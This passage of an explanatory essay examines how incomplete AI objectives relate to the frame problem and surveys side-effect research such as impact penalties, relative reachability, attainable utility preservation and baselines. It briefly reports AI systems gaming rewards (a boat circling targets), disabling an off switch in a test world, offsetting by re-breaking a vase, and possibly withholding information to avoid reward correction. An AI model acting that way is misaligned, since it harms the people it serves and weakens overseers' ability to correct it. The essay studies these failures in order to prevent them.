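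The device has one general safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. The device makes any outcome in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. Like the clause "unless something prevents it", the button is meant to cover cases nobody has listed. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. The safeguard fails because the device responds only to a press, and the button goes unpressed whether the user is dead or satisfied.

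Yudkowsky argues that the user wanted the mother to live but asked for her to be far from the building. Asking for her survival wouldn't be enough either, because a rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that doesn't, and a rescue in which the family dog dies is acceptable but not ideal. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

This is too strong as a claim about objectives in general. A thermostat's objective is very crude but mostly safe, because a thermostat can only switch the heating on and off. Yudkowsky allows for this by exempting genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. His conclusion is much more plausible for a machine with many ways of reaching its goal, including some its designers would never think of.

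He thinks a long but finite description could cover all the judgments a person would make, and he doesn't claim that the list of exceptions is infinite. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling of the story, is less careful. It calls the list of what not to do when baking a cake "endless", and gives using squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas as examples. A recipe that allows only flour, sugar, eggs and butter excludes squid and Toyotas at once, just as one condition about blocked exhausts excludes every vegetable, but the recipe doesn't exclude setting fire to the kitchen.

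### Who noticed the resemblance?

Yudkowsky's essay compares the patches to an imaginary arithmetic program whose programmers enter sums one at a time, such as fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty. He is criticizing the practice of writing knowledge by hand, so his target was close to the kind of AI in which the frame problem arose, though the essay doesn't mention that problem.

Amodei and colleagues named the frame problem in a 2016 footnote and described it as an obstacle to efficient specification in knowledge representation. They didn't explain how it related to side effects or connect it to any of the remedies they discussed. Four years later, Krakovna and colleagues wrote more explicitly that avoiding side effects "poses the same challenge" as the frame problem, because the designer must consider everything the agent shouldn't change.

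In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) called avoiding side effects "a version of the 'frame problem'" and cited the proceedings of a 1987 workshop on that problem. They returned to the comparison in their conclusion, saying that people often know what they want an agent to do but can't list everything they want it not to do. Being unable to list everything fits the qualification problem better, since people can list frame axioms if they have enough patience.

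Researchers who train machines by reward probably ran into the difficulty themselves, without being influenced by the older work, and noticed the resemblance afterwards. Both 2020 papers mention the frame problem when introducing their subject, but their methods come from reinforcement learning, not from circumscription or successor state axioms. This evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers can absorb an idea without citing it.

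*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the comparison furthest. Its "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values will misfit situations that the AI system itself brings about. For example, once millions of people use AI to generate text, whether a human wrote something becomes an ethical question that nobody had in mind when encoding the values. Despite its name, this problem is mostly about an open vocabulary, where new concepts keep being needed, and has little to do with what actions leave unchanged. The example is good, but "any" seems too strong, because a rule against injuring people still makes sense after a machine starts writing text, even if it needs new exceptions.

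### What a contract leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the designer of a reward function to someone hiring a worker. A complete contingent contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world, but writing one is routinely impossible in practice. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through and drafting extra terms costs time and money. A court may be unable to verify that a condition held. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

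Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Presumably neither party means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. These exceptions are unlisted, like the potato in the tailpipe.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would need the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are too many possible outputs to go through. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. However, one formula can score any number of outputs, just as McCarthy's four axioms covered any number of blocks, so the harder problem is that nobody knows a formula that scores them all correctly.

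Incomplete contracts usually work well anyway. If an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across the room, and a vase turns up in her path, she walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but it has implied terms. If she broke the vase, the employer might charge her or fire her, other people might hear about it and not hire her, and she might feel ashamed. Courts and social norms fill the gaps, and both parties can usually predict how. The worker can expect that she must avoid breaking things, but that she doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks her out.

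This is an advantage over axioms. A judge can decide after the hurricane whether it excuses the farmer, so nobody has to list hurricanes beforehand. No judge interprets the dialling rule, so logicians had to tell the machine in advance what to assume in unlisted cases.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and that count such a judgment against an action. They consider writing the community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Their approach would save the designer from listing objects, such as vases, that the robot shouldn't break. But the designer would still have to make the prediction affect the robot's choices, because the robot, unlike a worker who already cares about her wages and reputation, acts only on what its objective covers. The prediction would also have to be accurate in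 unusual cases, or the machine might choose a harmful action because it wrongly predicts that nobody will object.

Adding something people value to an objective can make the result worse, a danger that has no clear counterpart in axioms. In an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a school could pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Scores matter, but teachers would then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. A fixed salary might work better. In ordinary logic, adding a true axiom never makes a description less accurate, so completing an objective piece by piece is riskier than completing a description.

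### Three goods and one budget

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model what an optimiser does to a good that its objective omits. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is always better. Because the attributes share a constraint, such as a limited budget or limited attention, raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot changes the world step by step until its score is as high as the constraint allows.

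To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three goods share a budget of 9, and their true value is the sum of their square roots:

U = √a + √b + √c

The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The budget starts out split equally, and the robot's objective omits c, so its score is just √a + √b. It moves the budget into a and b:

| Amounts of a, b and c | Robot's score | True value |
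|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.75, 3.75 and 1.5 | 3.87 | 5.10 |
| 4.5, 4.5 and 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the robot stopped while an omitted attribute, c, was still above its minimum. It could take a little from c without lowering its score and use that to increase a, which the objective includes. This would raise its score, so it hadn't reached its highest score when it stopped.

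Halfway to the final state, the robot has made slightly more than half its eventual gain, but the owner has lost only about a tenth of what they will lose in total. The harm therefore depends on both what the objective omits and how hard the robot optimises. In an example from the paper, a company ranks posts for revenue and the quality of users' engagement, but not for content diversity or community well-being. The overall value rises at first and then falls, so early results can be misleading.

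Omitting an attribute from the objective doesn't always lower the true value. If all 9 units had started in c, the true value would have been 3, and the robot would have raised it to 4.24 while reducing c to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger assumptions to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

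The square roots can't illustrate this result, because c can't fall below zero and so the owner can't lose more than c's starting value. Suppose instead that each good contributes −e⁻ˣ, where x is its amount, and that c can go into debt. An equal split is then worth −0.15. If c can fall no lower than −3, the robot ends with 6, 6 and −3, and the true value is about −20. If the floor is −10, the true value is about −22,000. The robot's own score improves by less than 0.1 in both cases.

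The model explains well why an optimiser might sacrifice something valuable for a tiny gain, as when the robot breaks the vase in the living room to save four seconds. But it relies on a strong assumption, that everything competes for the same resource. If changing the colour of the walls doesn't help the robot move the box, it has no reason to repaint them, even if its objective omits their colour. So the theorem shows what happens to omitted things that stand in the robot's way, and a designer may not know beforehand which things those are.

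### A failed proof or a broken vase

Leaving something out of an objective seems seriously different from leaving out an axiom. In the phone call that McCarthy and Hayes formalised, the machine could not complete its proof without the missing frame axioms, so the programmer could see that something was missing, and the failure did no harm. If a designer leaves the vase out of a robot's objective, the robot still finds a plan, carries it out and gets a high score, even if it breaks the vase.

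The difficulty of writing axioms is less serious once the machine uses default reasoning. If the machine assumes that an action will succeed "unless there is known reason for it not to", in the words of *Reasoning about Action* (2011), a gap in its axioms no longer stops it from acting.

An incomplete description of the environment can cause the same harm as an incomplete objective. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces side effects to models that ignore parts of the environment.

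This reply mostly succeeds. Whether an omission leads to a failed proof or a successful plan depends on whether the machine uses defaults, and almost any useful machine needs them. But an incomplete description still differs from an incomplete objective, because it leads the robot to predict falsely that the vase will survive. Often the robot's own task fails too, as when the car won't start. With an incomplete objective, the task succeeds and every prediction can be true.

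### Searching for gaps

A potato may get into a tailpipe by accident or because a child put it there, but nothing is searching for an obstacle that the programmer forgot. An optimiser does something close to such a search, because it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. If an omission from the objective allows a higher score, the optimiser tends to find a plan that exploits it.

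Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get the mother out of the building, and only the one that takes her farthest involves an explosion. Someone picking at random would choose it about once in a thousand tries, but a machine that maximizes her distance from the building would choose it every time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a real case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling targets on the course without finishing the race.

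This weakens the case for relying on defaults. If blocked tailpipes are rare, it is reasonable to assume that the tailpipe is clear. Most plans have no terrible side effects either, but assuming this of an optimiser's plan is much less reasonable, since the optimiser may have selected the plan for the feature that causes them.

But a planner can also exploit gaps in a description. If the description of a house leaves out a glass door, a planner that looks for the fastest route may send the robot into the door. Similarly, a machine that minimizes abnormalities in the Yale shooting problem can select the model in which the gun unloads itself. Any process that selects the best-scoring candidate can select one whose score depends on an error in the description or the objective.

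The two errors affect the machine differently, though. The robot that hits the glass door fails at its task, so if it learns from its results, it will stop choosing that route. The boat gets more points by going in circles, so further training on the same points only makes it better at circling. Optimisation makes both kinds of gap more dangerous, but experience tends to close gaps in a description, while it can make a machine better at exploiting gaps in its objective.

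### Who corrects the objective?

A robot that doesn't find a cup in the cupboard has evidence that its record is wrong, but a broken vase gives it no evidence that its objective is wrong.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this difference. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky objects to citing his essay as a claim that advanced machines couldn't understand or predict human values. He says the essay is about how complex those values are, and therefore how much a machine would have to be made to value. A machine could know that nobody wants the building to explode and still pursue an objective based only on distance.

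The best reply is that designers can observe people's reactions too. When the owner complains about the vase, the designer learns that the objective was wrong and can change it, much as a programmer adds a sentence about glue after a block gets stuck. Machines can also learn objectives from people's choices.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated correction can work in theory. In one version of their model, a person gives the robot a new objective at regular intervals. Each small step then improves the person's situation, as long as the objective covers the attributes where a given use of resources currently adds the most value, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world too fast for the person to react. So a designer who can't write a complete objective may still be able to keep updating an incomplete one.

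These conditions are hard to meet. According to Krakovna and colleagues, designers usually adjust a reward function by hand when they notice undesirable behaviour, but this can be tedious and doesn't prevent side effects that nobody foresaw or observed. Reactions also need interpretation. An owner who shouts after the crash may be upset about the vase, the noise or the water on the floor. For the machine to learn from the shouting, someone has to specify what the shouting is evidence for, and that specification can be wrong in the same way as the Regret Button.

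A machine may also have a reason to avoid having its objective corrected. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a more advanced robot that expects people to rewrite its rewards might withhold information to keep its current ones. A false belief about where a cup is doesn't create this problem, because a robot that needs the cup has reason to correct the belief, whereas one that scores well by breaking vases has no reason of its own to find out whether it should break them.

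## Can a machine be told to leave alone whatever its objective omits?

A designer who can't list everything a robot should preserve could instead give it one general instruction not to change anything its objective doesn't mention. In logic, the law of inertia lets a machine assume that a vase stays intact unless something breaks it. The instruction turns this assumption into a rule that the robot must keep the vase intact unless its task requires otherwise.

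The instruction to leave everything else alone is as short as the law of inertia, but it fails differently. If someone leaves a hot cup of tea on the table, a robot that assumes the tea will stay hot is wrong, but it can correct its mistake with a thermometer. A robot ordered to keep everything as it is has a reason to reheat the tea when it cools.

### The softbot and the full disk

An early version of the idea came from logic-based planning. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming people, which outranks a robot's duty to obey orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a similar rule that an ordinary planning program could apply.

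They defined two kinds of constraint. The first, dont-disturb, names a condition that no action may make false:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here f can be any file, so the condition is that each file is on tape or still exists. The softbot only has to avoid new violations. If someone deleted a file without a backup before the softbot started, it doesn't have to recover the file.

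Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. Deleting paper.tex violates the constraint above unless the file is on tape. The planner can still add the action if the harmful effect was already true at the start. If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition doesn't hold. It can also add a step that makes the action harmless, in this case copying the file to tape first. If none of these options works, it has to drop the action and look for another way to free space.

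The second kind of constraint, restore, has to hold only when the plan is finished. Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may decompress old mail to search it, but should compress it again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it, so the softbot refuses an order if the only way to carry it out is to destroy valuable files, but obeys even if a file has to stay uncompressed.

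This ranking is sensible, but someone still has to write the constraints, and a user who forgets to protect photographs may lose them. *Expectation Alignment* describes one reason people forget: they ignore outcomes they wrongly think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Weld and Etzioni's notation can also forbid the agent to change a property in any way. Applying this ban to every property would remove the need to list anything, but the softbot could not then free any disk space, because deleting even a temporary file is a change and dont-disturb outranks the goal.

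Weld and Etzioni saw that some tasks require damage. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and they thought the question was how many to break. They considered telling the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan.

### Charging for impact

Later researchers replaced the ban with a charge. An impact penalty lets the robot change things outside its task, but deducts points for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form, slightly simplified here, as:

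total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b)

In this formula, s is the current state and b is the baseline state that the robot compares it with. The term d measures how far s departs from b, and the weight β sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

Suppose a robot can cross a room in four steps by walking through a vase, or in six steps by going round it. Reaching the other side pays 1 and each step costs 0.1, so the short route earns 0.6 and the long one 0.4. Suppose also that breaking the vase counts as an impact of 0.5, which the robot pays for once:

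| Route | Task reward | Impact | Total with β = 0.3 | Total with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, through the vase | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Six steps, round the vase | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The short route leads by 0.2, so the penalty changes the robot's choice only if 0.5β > 0.2, which means β > 0.4.

The weight β can also be too high. Suppose making an omelette earns 0.5 after deducting for the steps, and breaking the eggs has an impact of 0.5. The robot makes the omelette only if β is below 1, so any weight between 0.4 and 1 saves the vase and still allows the omelette. But if the deviation measure gave the broken vase an impact of only 0.1, β would have to exceed 2 to save it, and the robot would stop making omelettes. Adjusting the weight can't correct errors in the relative sizes of the impacts.

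Earlier methods often measured impact by whether the robot could still get back to the baseline state. This treats all irreversible changes alike. Once the robot has broken one vase it can't get back, so breaking 99 more costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states the robot can no longer reach:

d(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

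In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has ten squares where the robot can stand and a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the ten states with a broken vase. The average loss is 10/20, the impact of 0.5 used above.

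By this measure, breaking a hundred vases has more impact than breaking one, but less than twice as much. With two vases in the room there are 40 states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking both makes three quarters unreachable, so the impacts are 0.5 and 0.75. In general, breaking k vases has an impact of 1 − ½ᵏ. If the robot also keeps track of whether a sheet of scrap paper is whole, tearing the paper has the same impact as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which would help but would again require asking people what they value.

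### Protecting goals that nobody has

The same idea works with goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed charging an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. As Turner and colleagues wrote the rule in 2020, with n other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

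R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Each of the other goals is an auxiliary reward function, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could get from the i-th function by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that reward as well as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three auxiliary goals: standing by the window, keeping the vase intact and putting flowers in it. Breaking the vase leaves the first at 5, lowers the second from 8 to 0 and lowers the third from 4 to 0. The average change is (0 + 8 + 4)/3 = 4, and the robot's penalty is λ times that.

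The method also works with auxiliary rewards generated at random, a result that Turner called surprising in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This matters because the method would be no better than a list if someone had to choose goals that involve vases. Random rewards likely work because destroying things makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will then often preserve its ability to do what the designer really wanted.

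This matters because the designer may correct the objective later. Turner and his co-authors described reward design as a repeated game and concluded that "misspecification may be inevitable, but it need not be disastrous". If the vase is intact when the owner complains, the designer can still fix the problem.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of this in a small world where an agent can disable its own off switch. When they compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses left it alone. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for becoming able to do something useful.

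### Green cells in a computer game

The first tests used worlds with a few dozen states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves around and can create or destroy cells next to it. In some tasks it earns points for building grey cells in marked areas, and in another for removing red ones. The researchers also wanted it to leave green cells alone, but it gets no points for doing so. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

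The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could get after each action. The agent then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. A comparison agent trained for all five million steps on the points alone. One task needed an extra million steps. For most tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained each type of agent five times on each set.

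| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Points, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The agent disturbed fewer green cells in every task, although neither its objective nor its penalty referred to them. This is good evidence that a general penalty can protect things the designers never named. The higher scores on two tasks are harder to interpret, but Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn.

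They also tried a cruder method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty prevented more side effects than their own method when the agent was removing red cells or building among many green ones, though the agent earned fewer points. Little changed on its own in those tasks, so the penalty nearly matched the researchers' measure of side effects. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually scored nothing.

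The results are weaker evidence about kitchens. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used in training, and agents that trained on more levels tended to cause more side effects. One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, which the researchers couldn't explain. When they raised the final value of λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### What to compare with when the world changes by itself

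Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent caused change, so the obvious baseline was the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues dropped this assumption in a tiny model of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The robot only has to walk to a goal, which it can do without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot can't get back to the starting state. A penalty that uses that state as its baseline therefore gives the robot an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

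On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. With either the relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty, measured against the starting state, it scored 0, so the penalty caused the kind of interference it was supposed to prevent.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a toy train that runs around a track, so its position keeps changing. A robot penalized for every departure from the starting features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

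The obvious repair is to compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot gets no penalty when that happens. But this baseline can make the robot undo its own work. In another test, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end, and the robot gets 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off the belt, collected its points and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Without any penalty, the robot scored 0.98 on this task.

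The stepwise inaction baseline prevents offsetting because it is updated at every step to the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot is penalized as soon as it lifts the vase. At the next step, the vase is intact in both the baseline and the actual state, so undoing the lift would not reduce the penalty.

This creates a problem with delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures. The robot takes its latest action in one and skips it in the other, then does nothing further in either. With this addition, relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty avoided the bad behaviour in all three of the paper's main test worlds.

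The stepwise baseline still depends on what "doing nothing" means. A car on a winding road will crash as soon as the robot driving it stops steering. The robot's actions are compared with that crash, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline for driving, but they admit that it's hard to define such a baseline for every task. A nurse robot's baseline might be to keep monitoring the patient, and a cook robot's might be to keep stirring.

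These results also call for caution because of how the researchers chose β. For each penalty in each test world, they tried eight values and kept the one that scored best according to the designers' true preferences, a score the robot never saw. A designer who could measure unwanted side effects this well would have much less need for a general penalty. Turner and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect, because they adjusted their settings only on the easiest building task and then used them for the others.

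### Changes that people want

A better baseline doesn't identify which of the robot's own changes are welcome. In one of the tests by Shah and colleagues, the toy train stops unless someone puts in a new battery. The owner wants the train to keep running, but the robot is rewarded only for reaching a door. The impact penalties count moving a battery as a side effect, so a robot subject to them lets the train stop.

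Shah and colleagues proposed using the way people have left their surroundings to infer what they want. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates this with a room containing a large house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one still knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and nobody would have taken such trouble without caring about it.

The method considers different reward functions θ that a person might have been pursuing before the robot arrived. For each one, it calculates how likely the person was to leave the room in the state s₀ in which the robot finds it:

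p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely. It assumes that people almost always choose an action that is much better for them than the alternatives, and choose nearly at random when the actions are about equally good.

Suppose a vase stands where Alice often walks, and that if she didn't care about it, she would have a 1 in 2 chance of breaking it on each trip. After ten trips, the chance that the vase was still intact would be 1 in 1,024. If she does care, it will almost certainly be intact. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she wants it unbroken. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it would look the same whether or not she cared about walking on it.

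The method then adds the inferred preferences to the reward that the designer wrote. With it, the robot avoided the vase, left the train running on its track and supplied it with batteries. It also picked apples without any instructions, after finding two already in a basket. Neither impact penalty in the comparison led the robot to pick apples, since a penalty can only discourage actions.

However, the robot broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken. That vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. Both impact penalties protected it. Inference therefore misses whatever people never had occasion to protect, although it avoids the penalties' problem of blocking changes that people want.

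Inference can also get a preference wrong. After seeing that one battery was gone and the train was running, the robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The mistake was harmless here. The researchers also had to tell the robot how its world works and which features to consider. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both inputs with learned models and reproduced a specific skill of a simulated robot from a single state.

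### Leaving room for others

The penalties described so far protect what the robot itself can still do. A tall robot that puts the scissors on a high shelf can still reach them, but a child no longer can. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues made this point with a similar example and returned to STRIPS to protect other agents' goals directly.

The paper's main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. No animal will enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, but the truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning blocks only one. The planner minimises the number of blocked goals, or a weighted sum if some goals matter more or are more likely.

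Klassen and colleagues compared this with changing as few fluents as possible. In the wildlife example, the planner that minimised changes made 13 instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals. In another test problem, it made two changes instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The number of things a robot changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it interferes with people's goals.

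The comparison covered only 12 problems, and the ordinary planner blocked a goal in only five of them. Three of those five were versions of the same problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The more careful method was also slower, taking 38 seconds instead of half a second to plan in the wildlife example. It accounts only for what others can do after the robot has finished, so it doesn't stop the truck from running over the raccoon's food while the raccoon is eating.

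Someone must also supply the goals worth protecting. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot that protects the goals on its list may even do more harm to goals left off it. Listing every possible goal would avoid this, but many goals conflict, and most are goals that nobody has.

### What people still have to specify

All these methods need a description of the world that includes the harm. If the robot's description doesn't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, the short and long routes across the room end in the same state. The impact is then 0 for both routes, and no value of β will make the robot take the long one.

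The description can also contain too much. Suppose a penalty counts changed fluents, and the description includes Fodor's fridgeons, which are particles that count as fridgeons only while the fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then incurs a far larger penalty than breaking the vase. Relative reachability handles this better, because fridgeons add no new states and the robot can always switch the fridge back on. It still doesn't help when the description leaves something out.

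Missing variables are probably the more common problem. Klassen and colleagues observe that people usually design planning problems by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), incomplete models are inevitable for systems that operate in the open world. With a penalty, the designer doesn't have to list what to preserve, but someone still has to provide a vocabulary that includes it. This helps, since it is easier to record whether objects are intact than to decide how much each one matters. But the vocabulary is still open-ended, which also made the qualification problem hard.

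Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that models learned from data could help, because they may represent the world in enough detail for a planner to detect side effects that its users didn't think of. They also warn that such models may lead people to leave more out of the goals they write.

People also have to choose the penalty weight, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) says the attainable-utility method gives no principled way to set λ for a given level of safety. For language-model agents, the paper's method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and penalizes an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. It adjusts the weight during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. Someone still has to choose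 the overseers, the default action and the target, and define what counts as a bad outcome.

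## Do learned models know what actions change and what can stop them?

People who describe a robot's world by hand leave things out, but most AI engineers no longer write such descriptions. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure uses examples to adjust these numbers so that the network's predictions become more accurate. If the examples include enough dropped cups and flat batteries, perhaps nobody has to write down what breaks a cup or stops a car.

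### What learning makes easier

Learning deals with much of the frame problem. A network that predicts what a robot's camera will see after each action needs no frame axioms. In its training examples, the walls almost never change colour when someone moves a cup, so training makes the network less likely to predict that they will. If the owner also wants the robot to track the temperature in the kitchen, the owner can add a thermometer and collect more data instead of writing new frame axioms.

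A network can also learn how long things usually last. People at home tend to stay there for the next five minutes but not for the next week. McCarthy's logic had to treat each departure as an abnormality, while a network can learn how likely one is.

The strongest evidence for learning comes from large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then usually trained further to answer questions. That text mentions blocked exhausts, missing oars and glue, so nobody has to add the word "glue" to the machine's vocabulary. The qualification problem was so hard because this vocabulary had to be open-ended. These models also do much of what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker, since anyone can give them a new fact in plain English.

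### Inertia as a design choice

Engineers often build the law of inertia into a network instead of waiting for the network to learn it. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. In a common design, the network f predicts only the change:

next state = current state + f(current state, action)

Suppose the state consists of 50 numbers, such as the positions of objects, and the network f predicts how much each one will change. If f outputs 50 zeros, it predicts that nothing changes, so it has to learn only the exceptions. STRIPS also assumes by default that nothing changes, but here the data determine the exceptions. The network can therefore learn that tea cools when nobody touches it, which a STRIPS program never would.

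Without this design, the network has to reproduce all 50 numbers at every step, including those that stay the same, and small errors add up. If each prediction shifted a vase by a tenth of a millimetre in the same direction, the vase would be 10 centimetres out of place after 1,000 steps. Predicting only the change usually reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it, because f rarely outputs exactly zero.

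Bayesian networks, which Boutilier and Goldszmidt examined in connection with the frame problem in 1996, build in inertia differently. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable. With 50 true-or-false fluents, a single table of an action's effects would need a row for each of the 2⁵⁰ possible prior states of the world. If each fluent has its own table and depends on at most three earlier fluents, each table needs at most eight rows, so 400 rows are enough for all 50. A fluent that the action doesn't affect needs only two rows, one keeping it true if it was true and the other keeping it false if it was false.

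A missing arrow means that one thing has no direct influence on another, so it replaces many frame axioms. But an arrow can be left out by mistake. If there is no arrow from pushing a box to the state of the vase, the network predicts that the vase survives, just as a STRIPS program does when its delete list omits the vase. So in both designs people kept the law of inertia and used data to fill in the details.

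Language models have no such rule. They process the conversation so far, which may contain facts that are no longer true. If a user writes that the cup is in the cupboard and later that someone moved it to the table, both sentences remain in the text, and the model has to infer where the cup is now. McCarthy and Hayes avoided this problem by labeling each fact with the situation in which it holds.

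### What the data leave out

Critics can reply that learning only hid the old problems. What a network predicts well depends on what its training data cover. If a robot crossed a living room 10,000 times in training without hitting a vase, its network has no examples of what happens when it does. The network still makes a prediction, which may well be that the vase stays intact, as it did on every trip. A person could read a STRIPS delete list and see that it doesn't mention the vase, but nobody can find that gap by reading the network's billion weights.

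A network's omissions are not much harder to find than a handwritten list's. A reader notices that a list omits vases only if they think of vases, and someone who thinks of vases can also test the network on them. Nobody could tell when a handwritten list was complete either. But with a network, people lose certainty about the cases they did think of. An entry on a delete list applies every time, whereas a network that predicts correctly in one test may fail when the lighting or the wording changes.

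A network also has to use the right information at the right moment, and Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) doubted that abandoning explicit rules would solve this relevance problem. Dennett's robot R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't use it. Similarly, a language model may correctly state, when asked, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. It may still fail to use that fact when nobody mentions it, or use it at first and lose track of it later in a long task. A correct answer about a fact is poor evidence that a model will use the fact unprompted or keep using it.

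### Ten facts about a city

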